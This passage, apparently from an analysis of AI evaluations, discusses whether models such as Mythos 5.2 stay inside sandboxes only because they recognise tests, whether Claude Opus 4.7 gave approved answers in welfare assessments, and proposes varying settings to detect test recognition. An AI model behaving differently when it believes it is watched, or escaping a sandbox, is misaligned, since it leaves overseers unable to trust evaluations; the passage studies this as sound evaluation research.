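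Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model recognising the test. If Mythos 5.2 had recognised 90% of the scenarios and stayed inside the sandbox in all of those, its rate in the other 10% would be 31%, worse than the overall rate for Mythos 5.1. Nothing suggests that recognition had so large an effect, but the 3.1% figure can't rule it out.

Critics make a similar complaint about welfare assessments. The commentary *Opus 4.8 Part 2* doubts that a conversation with Anthropic's staff in an obvious welfare assessment shows what a model is really like, and suspects that Claude Opus 4.7 was giving approved answers about its preferences. Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states. That request is sensible, but it is also a self-report that training could have produced as easily as any other.

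To check whether a model answers differently because it recognises a test, researchers could keep the options fixed and vary the setting. This is better than sorting the answers by whether the model mentions a test, because harmful options arouse more suspicion than harmless ones, so the two groups would contain different questions. Researchers could ask directly whether a model prefers editing a short story or a tax guide. In another conversation, they could have a user supply both documents and say there is time to edit only one. If the model favours the story when asked directly but the tax guide when given the documents, the questionnaire predicts its conduct poorly. If it favours the story in both settings, recognising the test could still explain the result, but only if the model also recognised the second setting as a test and reacted to it in the same way.
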